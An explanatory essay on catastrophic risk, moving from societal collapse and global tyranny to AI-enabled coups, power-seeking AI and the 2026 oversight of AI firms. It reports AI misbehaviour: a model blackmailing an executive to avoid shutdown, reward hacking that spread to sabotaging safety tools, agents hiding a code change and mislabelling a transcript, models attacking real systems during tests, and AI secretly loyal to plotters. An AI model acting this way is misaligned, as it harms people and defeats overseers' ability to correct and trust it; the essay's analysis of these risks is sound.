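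Researchers agree much less about why societies collapse, as *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) points out. In one influential theory, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and armies, but each addition costs more and achieves less, until the society can't cope with the next problem. Kemp puts more weight on inequality. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he argued that people with power tend to gain more of it, and that societies often become unstable after becoming highly unequal and hierarchical. If he is right, a ruler who removes every check on their power may look secure while making the state more fragile.

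### Whether a connected world is safer

Kemp thinks a future collapse would be much worse than past ones. States now control almost all habitable land, so people would have few places outside their reach to start again. More than half of humanity lives in cities, which past collapses hit hardest. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and a modern European uses more than 50 times as much energy per day as an ice-age hunter-gatherer. A government that collapses today might also have nuclear weapons.

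The worry is that regions could collapse together. If each of ten regions independently has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. Adding a 1 percent chance of a shock that brings down every region at once raises the risk to each region only to about 11 percent, but it raises the chance of losing all ten to at least one in a hundred. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) makes the related argument that a large population, which should be a buffer against bad luck, protects people much less if their misfortunes come at the same time.

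Connections can also prevent collapse, since a country whose harvest fails can buy food from another. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) turns Tainter's theory into a simulation of workers and administrators. Its simulated societies needed a minimum number of links to survive for long, but links beyond that number made no difference. The model has no countries or trade routes, so it can't show whether the real world has too many connections. It does suggest that cutting connections to make the world safer would be risky.

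Kemp's critics have mostly attacked the breadth of his claims. One reviewer quoted on Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* page says that Kemp admits to much "educated guesswork" in the first part of the book, and that his thesis later begins to "fray badly". A hostile article in Scoop says that he takes superficial beliefs about human nature for granted. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a friendlier review, notes that nearly everyone who lived in these millennia is missing from the historical record, a point Kemp makes himself. Palaces and royal inscriptions survive much better than peasants' homes, so nobody can be sure whether the people who left a ruined city died or moved to the countryside.

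A more basic limit is that the dataset contains no worldwide collapse, so it can't be used to estimate how likely one is or how long recovery would take. The 5,000 years of history mostly show that states don't last forever, and Kemp's case about the future depends on reasoning about cities, food and weapons. That reasoning seems right about the direction of change, but the size of the change is unknown.

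### How instability makes other threats worse

A weak government can make a catastrophe more likely without causing one. Under the formula from Oxford, if weak government increased by 50% both the chance that a disaster becomes global and the chance that a global disaster kills everyone, the risk of extinction would more than double, even if disasters started no more often.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, argued in the book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021) that populism makes catastrophes harder to prevent and manage. Populists claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. They build support on immediate grievances, so they have little reason to spend money on dangers that may be decades away. They also tend to attack the scientists, public institutions and international bodies that a pandemic response would depend on.

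In his more recent lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Leigh argues that governments of every kind prepare badly because the costs of prevention fall on today's voters, while many of the benefits go to other countries and to people not yet born. He points out that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020, despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and Zika. Most of those countries were stable. Populism may have made their failures worse, but it is hard to say by how much, because less populist governments made similar mistakes.

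The effect is easier to see in the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. Armed groups had fought over the region for more than two decades, and the government had done little to protect residents. Health workers had an effective vaccine but needed people to report symptoms and name their contacts. In a survey that September, Patrick Vinck and colleagues found that fewer than a third of adults in two affected cities trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and a quarter thought the outbreak was not real. People with less trust were less willing to be vaccinated.

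In December 2018 the electoral commission excluded both cities from the presidential election, citing Ebola as one reason. Protesters in one of them, Beni, attacked an Ebola centre, and patients fled. The outbreak lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people. Earlier in 2018, an outbreak in the country's calmer west had ended in under three months, with 33 deaths.

Liu and colleagues distinguish weaknesses caused by neglect from those caused by misguided action, and eastern Congo suffered from both. But Ebola barely spread abroad. Uganda had prepared for it and caught the few cases that crossed the border. Working institutions in a neighbouring country limited the damage, much as they did in past collapses. They had time to respond because Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids. An airborne virus might have crossed many borders before anyone noticed.

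Political upheaval doesn't always lead to disaster. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996, diplomats and engineers had moved all of them to Russia, despite an economic crisis. This supports the case for trusting institutions, but the transfer also depended on the United States, a stable rival that was willing to help pay for it.

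### Permanent tyranny

Fear of collapse can make a very strong government look attractive. The economist Bryan Caplan warned against this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to control every part of their subjects' lives. Caplan asked why the worst ones of the twentieth century did not last longer.

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their eventual successors were less committed to the system. The existence of freer and richer countries also undermined the regimes' claims about themselves. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian government might last indefinitely if it had no foreign rivals and could control the succession. A world government would have no foreign rivals. New technology might help it control the succession by keeping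 a leader alive much longer or by revealing which potential heirs were secretly disloyal.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 percent if the world comes under a single government and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall. These figures are guesses, but the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much he thinks the risk depends on keeping countries independent.

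Every past state has ended, and the largest empires have been especially short-lived, but all those states had rivals or at least outsiders. A world government would have neither, so it might last longer. A better reason to doubt that it would last is that its ruler might lack reliable information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so he can't know who supports him or what is going wrong. Such a regime would probably make terrible mistakes, as Mao's did when it caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. It might well fall in the end, but if it ruled the whole world, there would be no neighbours to help rebuild.

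A world government is also unlikely to arise, because nuclear powers probably wouldn't submit to one. Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions raises a different problem for Caplan. A world of independent countries is the best protection against global tyranny, but it may be unable to stop someone from building a weapon that ruins everyone. Neither Caplan nor Bostrom has shown which danger is greater, and the answer probably depends on technologies that don't exist yet.

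### AI and the power to refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Commanders of the special forces refused, and the coup failed within three days. Someone who could replace soldiers and officials with machines would not need their cooperation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes that AI systems will at some point match or exceed human experts in areas such as military strategy, hacking and persuasion. It argues that a few people who controlled such systems could then do work that used to need the cooperation of thousands, and describes several ways they could gain that control.

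A head of government could openly demand AI systems that are loyal to one person. If the armed forces came to rely on machines that obeyed the leader even when an order was illegal, generals and soldiers would no longer be able to block such orders by refusing to carry them out. Courts could still rule against the leader but would have nobody to enforce the ruling.

Someone at an AI company could also build a system that is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. The system would behave normally in tests and while working for customers, then help that person or group when an opportunity came. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, the system could pass this loyalty on to later systems without any human engineer's agreement. A government might unknowingly use such systems throughout its ministries and army, where they would act against it when given the chance.

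A small group could keep the most capable AI systems for itself. If one company's unreleased AI were far better at planning and hacking than anything its rivals or the government had, the company's leaders might be able to seize power without starting with an army. This would not count as a coup in Powell and Thyne's data, because their definition covers only plotters inside the state.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, including coups by the developers' own executives. They also want independent auditors to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several separate bodies to have access to the strongest systems. They say no single person should be able to command a large force of military AI.

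Sceptics reasonably reply that armies are cautious about equipment that could turn on them, and would be slow to put machines in charge of their weapons. A country would also still need workers to run its power stations, factories and ports, and those workers could strike. Competition between companies makes it less likely that one of them will gain a decisive lead. These points mostly suggest that a takeover would be difficult in the near future. Competition gives little protection against a secret loyalty in a product that everyone uses, and strikes become less effective as machines do more of the work.

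Soldiers' independence can do harm as well as good. In Madagascar, an elite army unit turned against the president during a mass uprising, and in Guinea-Bissau, senior officers annulled an election. Machines that reliably followed the constitution might have prevented both. AI could therefore make coups rarer, provided that someone trustworthy decided what the machines would obey and nobody could secretly change this. People could also lose their influence gradually, without a coup, if governments and employers stopped needing them.

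One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* questioned whether a takeover by people and a takeover by AI are separate risks. If a group used AI to seize a country and the AI then handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that developers can make AI do what people want. But the plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power, and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it during the coup. A misaligned system could keep control of the country for itself.

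The safeguards against these two dangers can also conflict. Developers would want an AI system that refuses illegitimate orders, even from the people in charge of it, to prevent a coup, but one that people can always correct or switch off to prevent loss of control. A system that judges which orders are legitimate might eventually reject all of them, including orders to accept correction or shut down.

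## Why advanced AI might escape human control

An AI system that resisted correction or shutdown would be a different kind of danger from a bomb, a terrorist cell or a failed state. The most careful argument that people might build one is the one Joseph Carlsmith set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In plainer words, its six premises are:

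1. People will become able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. People will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power against their makers' intentions than to build ones that sometimes would but still look worth using.
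4. Some systems in use will seek power in this way and do enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion worth.
5. The problem will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise depends on the earlier ones, so small doubts about several premises add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised this to more than 10 percent in 2022.

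Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, are far more certain, as the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests. In a shorter essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they and their co-writers argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect everyone to die if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

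In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems have to outperform people only at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability, or a single system that takes over the world alone.

### How capable models have become

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. Under the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour.

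Even specialists have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The record had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 was rough, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks to test it on. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

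The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 10 hours could become anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

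Real work also seems harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

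These gaps matter because taking power from people would involve a lot of messy work with no set of correct answers to check against. They are a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a prediction of when AI will be able to take power, though they don't refute Carlsmith's first premise, which is about what people will be able to build by 2070.

Later developments have supported the second premise. In 2021 Carlsmith thought companies might get by with narrow systems that don't plan, which he said would be a substantial comfort. Companies now sell agents that plan, because customers would rather have the work done than get advice on how to do it.

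### Can a machine want anything?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, used to doubt this step of the argument. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers describes his old objections as "layer-1 arguments", the first ones that come to mind, which people who know the subject answered long ago. He had avoided Yudkowsky and Soares's book partly because he feared it would give him moral duties he didn't want. When he did read it, he finished within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. He has also joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. But he is not a convinced pessimist, and says he is far too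 uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

The usual answer to the objection is that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems wanting things in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith asks only whether people can predict what a system will do by treating it as a planner that chooses actions for their expected results. A chess program may feel nothing about winning, but people can predict its moves better if they assume it plays to win. A thermostat fails the test because it has no model of the world to plan with.

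That answers the claim that machines can't have aims at all, but it is less clear that language models keep the same aims from one task to the next. A model that pursued whatever its latest instructions suggested could do a lot of harm, but it probably wouldn't spend months working against people. Carlsmith names muddled ideas about agency as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

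### Why training may produce the wrong aims

Developers train a modern AI system by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write aims into it.

Problems start when the score an AI system is trained to maximise only roughly matches what its developers want. Researchers once rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand where it only looked to the human judge as though it was grasping it. Both faults were easy to spot, but such faults would be harder to spot in work too complicated for people to follow.

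An AI system can perform perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody would notice until it was tested in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, since a system could understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else, much as people who know that evolution favours reproduction still use birth control.

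Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes failure almost certain. Many different aims could produce good behaviour in training, and they expect that humans would survive under very few of them if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. The comparison with evolution doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers can test a model, look for bad aims and train it again, whereas nobody supervised human evolution.

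In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This simple remedy is encouraging, but the experiment still showed that a flaw in scoring code could affect behaviour far removed from programming.

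Developers could be more confident about a model's aims if they could read them directly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that models are easier to understand than this suggests. He cited a neuron that responds to both cars and cats, which had seemed impossible to interpret but turned out to detect a V shape that both share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch.

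### Why most aims favour keeping power

Most wrong aims would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it serves. This could do serious harm, but engineers could find and fix the fault, so it is less dangerous than a system that acts to stop them.

Carlsmith expects capable planners to seek power by default because power is useful for almost any aim. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and having more money, computers or influence usually gives it more ways to finish. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. A simple version appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. The players learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although their rewards depended only on who could see whom.

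Pinker objects that intelligent beings need not become conquerors, and offers women as an example of intelligence without the drive to conquer. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends partly on how much effort it takes to gain power. Hardly anyone devotes their life to building a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Conscience and fear of punishment also hold people back, and an AI system might have neither. He accepts that training might teach systems never to consider plans to seize power.

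The best-known evidence comes from 2025 tests in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of scenarios, most often when the model faced replacement or conflicting goals. In one run, after reading emails suggesting that an executive planned to shut it down, the model threatened to reveal his affair. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

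Anthropic now blames the blackmail on online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says its newer models no longer blackmail, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the model may have been imitating fictional villains rather than working out that a shutdown would interrupt its task, and the tests are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they first seemed. The blackmail would harm the executive either way. Anthropic has since described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, so removing one kind of misconduct did not remove others.

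Good test results are also less reassuring if a system can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes among its preconditions that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. A system can also behave differently during a test without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria once tried to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves too quickly by testing each mutant separately and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards.

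### How this differs from a bomb

Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread. Most safety engineering relies on hazards not actively resisting control, but a capable AI system with the wrong aims might hide its flaws from inspectors and look for ways around its safeguards.

An advanced AI system could be dangerous because it could both plan and copy itself, and each copy would have all the skills of the original. Terrorists can plan around the police, but they can't copy themselves, and any recruit may betray them. Viruses copy themselves but can't plan. An AI system could also act much faster than people. Software can already read a long document before a person has finished the first page. A modern processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times, although this comparison exaggerates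 the difference because a cycle does far less than a thought.

Advanced AI could seriously weaken institutional checks. People might not notice the danger if the system behaved well whenever they were watching. Once it had copied itself to computers they didn't control, they might have little time to act, and they would need to know where every copy was to switch it off. A regulator, bank or army could also lose its independence, less noticeably, if it relied on the same model for its own work, because it would be asking one copy to supervise another. Even if everyone survived the failure, they might be unable to use what they had learned.

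The case that advanced AI might escape human control assumes that intelligence brings power, which it often doesn't. The usual argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Human power comes largely from culture, tools and cooperation, and a single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many wild places.

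But an AI system would start with access to much of that. It would learn from human writing, and it could use existing software and pay or persuade people to do physical work. How much it could do would depend mostly on how much access people gave it and how well they guarded the rest. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that a brilliant program in a sealed room could conquer the world by thinking, but companies don't plan to isolate their best models in this way.

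### Why anyone would release such a system

People generally don't use technology they know is dangerous. If planes crashed often, few people would fly, and nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes killed pets. Mistakes are also expensive for companies. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Carlsmith accepts all this, and concludes that the systems to worry about are those that perform very well in tests. Some developers might think these systems are safe. Others might suspect a problem but expect to contain it, or fear that a less careful rival would release something similar first. As with carbon emissions, the developer would get most of the benefit while the rest of the world shared the risk.

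The risk also grows with the number of developers. If 20 of them each had an independent 2 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 33 percent. Competition doesn't always lead to dangerous releases. Drug companies race one another to market, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits prevent the worst shortcuts. Carlsmith thinks only evidence about the AI industry can show whether the same will be true of AI.

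### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment, built by an outside partner, had left them connected. None of them had decided to break out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

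Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and some tried to stop. None hid what it had done or coordinated with other agents, so their behaviour fell short of a bid for power. More worryingly, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It published the transcript so that others could study it.

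OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and METR has investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, says companies were often unaware that their agents had caused disruption online that summer.

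Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, argue that the hacking incidents were failures of security, and that talk of a "rogue model" lets companies blame their products. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards AI doom as a story that the industry has imposed. Gebru and Bender are right about how Anthropic's models reached the internet, and better security would have prevented the harm. But security doesn't explain why a model carried on after recognising that the targets might be real, and the industry's self-interest doesn't explain why MIRI, which wants the industry to stop, also warns of AI doom.

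In these incidents, models pursued the tasks they were given past the point where their makers wanted them to stop, and companies found out late. People could still correct these mistakes because the models were not trying to prevent it. The incidents don't show AI systems seeking power for themselves.

### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Carlsmith's argument allows for gradual progress in AI, which many people expect will let developers fix each problem before the next one arrives. Gradual progress would help, since small failures would give warning of larger ones. But Carlsmith also expects more capable systems to make fewer of the mistakes that get them caught. If those systems still had the wrong aims, visible failures could become rarer while the danger grew, and developers might take the lack of failures as proof that their methods were working.

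Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study METR published in November 2026 of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. According to this summary, capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. At double the pace, a safety method that takes a year to develop arrives after as much progress as previously took two years.

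Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress on real work. Faster research could also speed up safety work, if developers chose to use it for that and could trust the results.

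### Would rival AI systems restrain one another?

States restrain each other partly because none is strong enough to defeat all the rest, and a world with many AI systems might have a similar balance. Developers could also use trustworthy systems to watch the others, which Carlsmith thinks may well help.

The benefit of using several AI monitors depends on how different they are. Suppose a company uses three, and each misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful action in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in ten, so the second and third add nothing. Models that different companies train on similar data with similar methods probably fall in between.

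A balance of power among AI systems might also exclude people. European empires competed fiercely in nineteenth-century Africa, but their rivalry did little to protect the Africans they colonised. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers this case because it concerns the combined effect of many systems and doesn't require any one of them to win. Rivalry would protect people only if some of the strongest systems reliably acted on their behalf, and whether developers can build such systems is the point in dispute.

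### AI as normal technology

The fullest opposing view is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology. They expect it to change the world over decades, through people and institutions that stay in charge, and argue that nobody should treat it as a new species.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like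 this make institutions cautious and give regulators time to act.

They also reject the idea of a superintelligence that far surpasses humanity. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people have always increased by using tools. They doubt that AI will be much better at forecasting or persuasion, two skills a takeover would need, than trained people using AI. They expect people to spend more of their jobs supervising AI as it does more of the work. Engineers already know many ways to control systems they don't fully trust, such as limiting their access, monitoring their behaviour and shutting them down automatically when something looks wrong.

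On this view, misalignment is the most speculative of the catastrophic risks. A system that followed its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would give it large ones. In a reply to the 2023 statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a malicious person using AI would be able to do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also distinguishes AI safety, an ordinary engineering concern, from AI doom.

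Narayanan and Kapoor improve on Pinker's comparison with bridges because they explain what would slow AI down and how people could control systems whose aims they can't verify. Naam's data support their account, as does AI models' poor performance on tasks that need judgement. The account is weaker on deception. People would never give large jobs to a system that failed openly at small ones, but Carlsmith worries about a system that does small jobs well in order to be given large ones.

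The brakes they describe also work best after a product leaves the laboratory. Hospitals can take years to adopt a model, but AI developers use their own models immediately, including to build the next ones. The incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, before any cautious customer could decide whether to adopt the models. As Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably point out, better isolation would have prevented many of these incidents, and it is the kind of ordinary precaution they recommend. But the developers had not taken it, even though they had good reason to.

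## The checks on AI in 2026

After the incidents of summer 2026, the American government obtained safety promises from six companies, and the European Commission questioned two of them. Courts, investors, voters and journalists already provided some checks. Together, these old and new checks meet some of the five conditions for a working check fairly well. They do worst on power, because many of them, especially in the United States, work only while the companies cooperate.

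### Who would notice

Developers are in the best position to notice a dangerous model, because they see it first and keep the records. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company will add once a model has them. Companies act on these frameworks, as Anthropic did when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 5. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI says so publicly.

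The US government mostly knows only what AI companies choose to tell it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes how developers can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. The government has kept the details of this arrangement confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish them. Until the White House does, outsiders can't tell what officials look for or what they might miss.

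In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour at once. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force is also building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Its leaders said they would not tolerate delayed notification. However, no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it is unclear what the task force would do to a company that kept quiet.

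Journalists have uncovered information that AI companies did not volunteer. In September the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the press can't compel anyone to act, and stories like this depend on insiders who are willing to talk.

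Even an honest developer could miss a problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that measurements of AI abilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that the most advanced models can frequently detect when someone is testing them.

### Whether there would be time

A president facing a nuclear alarm might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, while people who regulate AI usually have, and use, weeks or months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission's AI Office was looking into the matter by October and was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that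 a decision on formal proceedings could slip into January.

If AI abilities are advancing at twice their earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a company could replace a model twice before regulators finish investigating it. This could happen even if regulators opened the case within five or six months, which would be quick for most industries.

Voters are an even slower check, since Americans don't choose another president until November 2028. By then, the software tasks that AI can complete will be roughly ten times as long if their length keeps growing at its average rate since 2019.

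If a system began copying itself to outside computers, people would have to respond within hours, too fast for any of these procedures to help much. The response would depend on the developer's ability to shut the system down and on the security staff of the companies it reached.

### Whether the checkers are independent

The main American response to the summer's incidents is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed, described it as only a start.

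The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force agreed some with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Choose an outside auditor |
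| End of December 2026 | Say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

The promises remain voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

An auditor that the company chooses and pays is better than none, but the history of accounting gives reason for caution. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no such board. However, Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

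The industry may also end up writing its own rules. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, might let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Self-regulation can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects their plants, and it has a good reputation. But the operators know that a government regulator can shut a plant down if the institute fails.

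The American government is also less independent of the industry than a regulator should be, because Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. The European Commission has less at stake in these companies, none of which is European.

### What the checkers can compel

Neither the June order nor the accord gives the US government authority to approve or block the release of a model, though the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". A 2025 California law goes further, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than a million times that maximum penalty.

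The Commission has much more power on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher. For example, a company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A company that can raise $30 billion from investors could afford this, but losing the European market would hurt it more.

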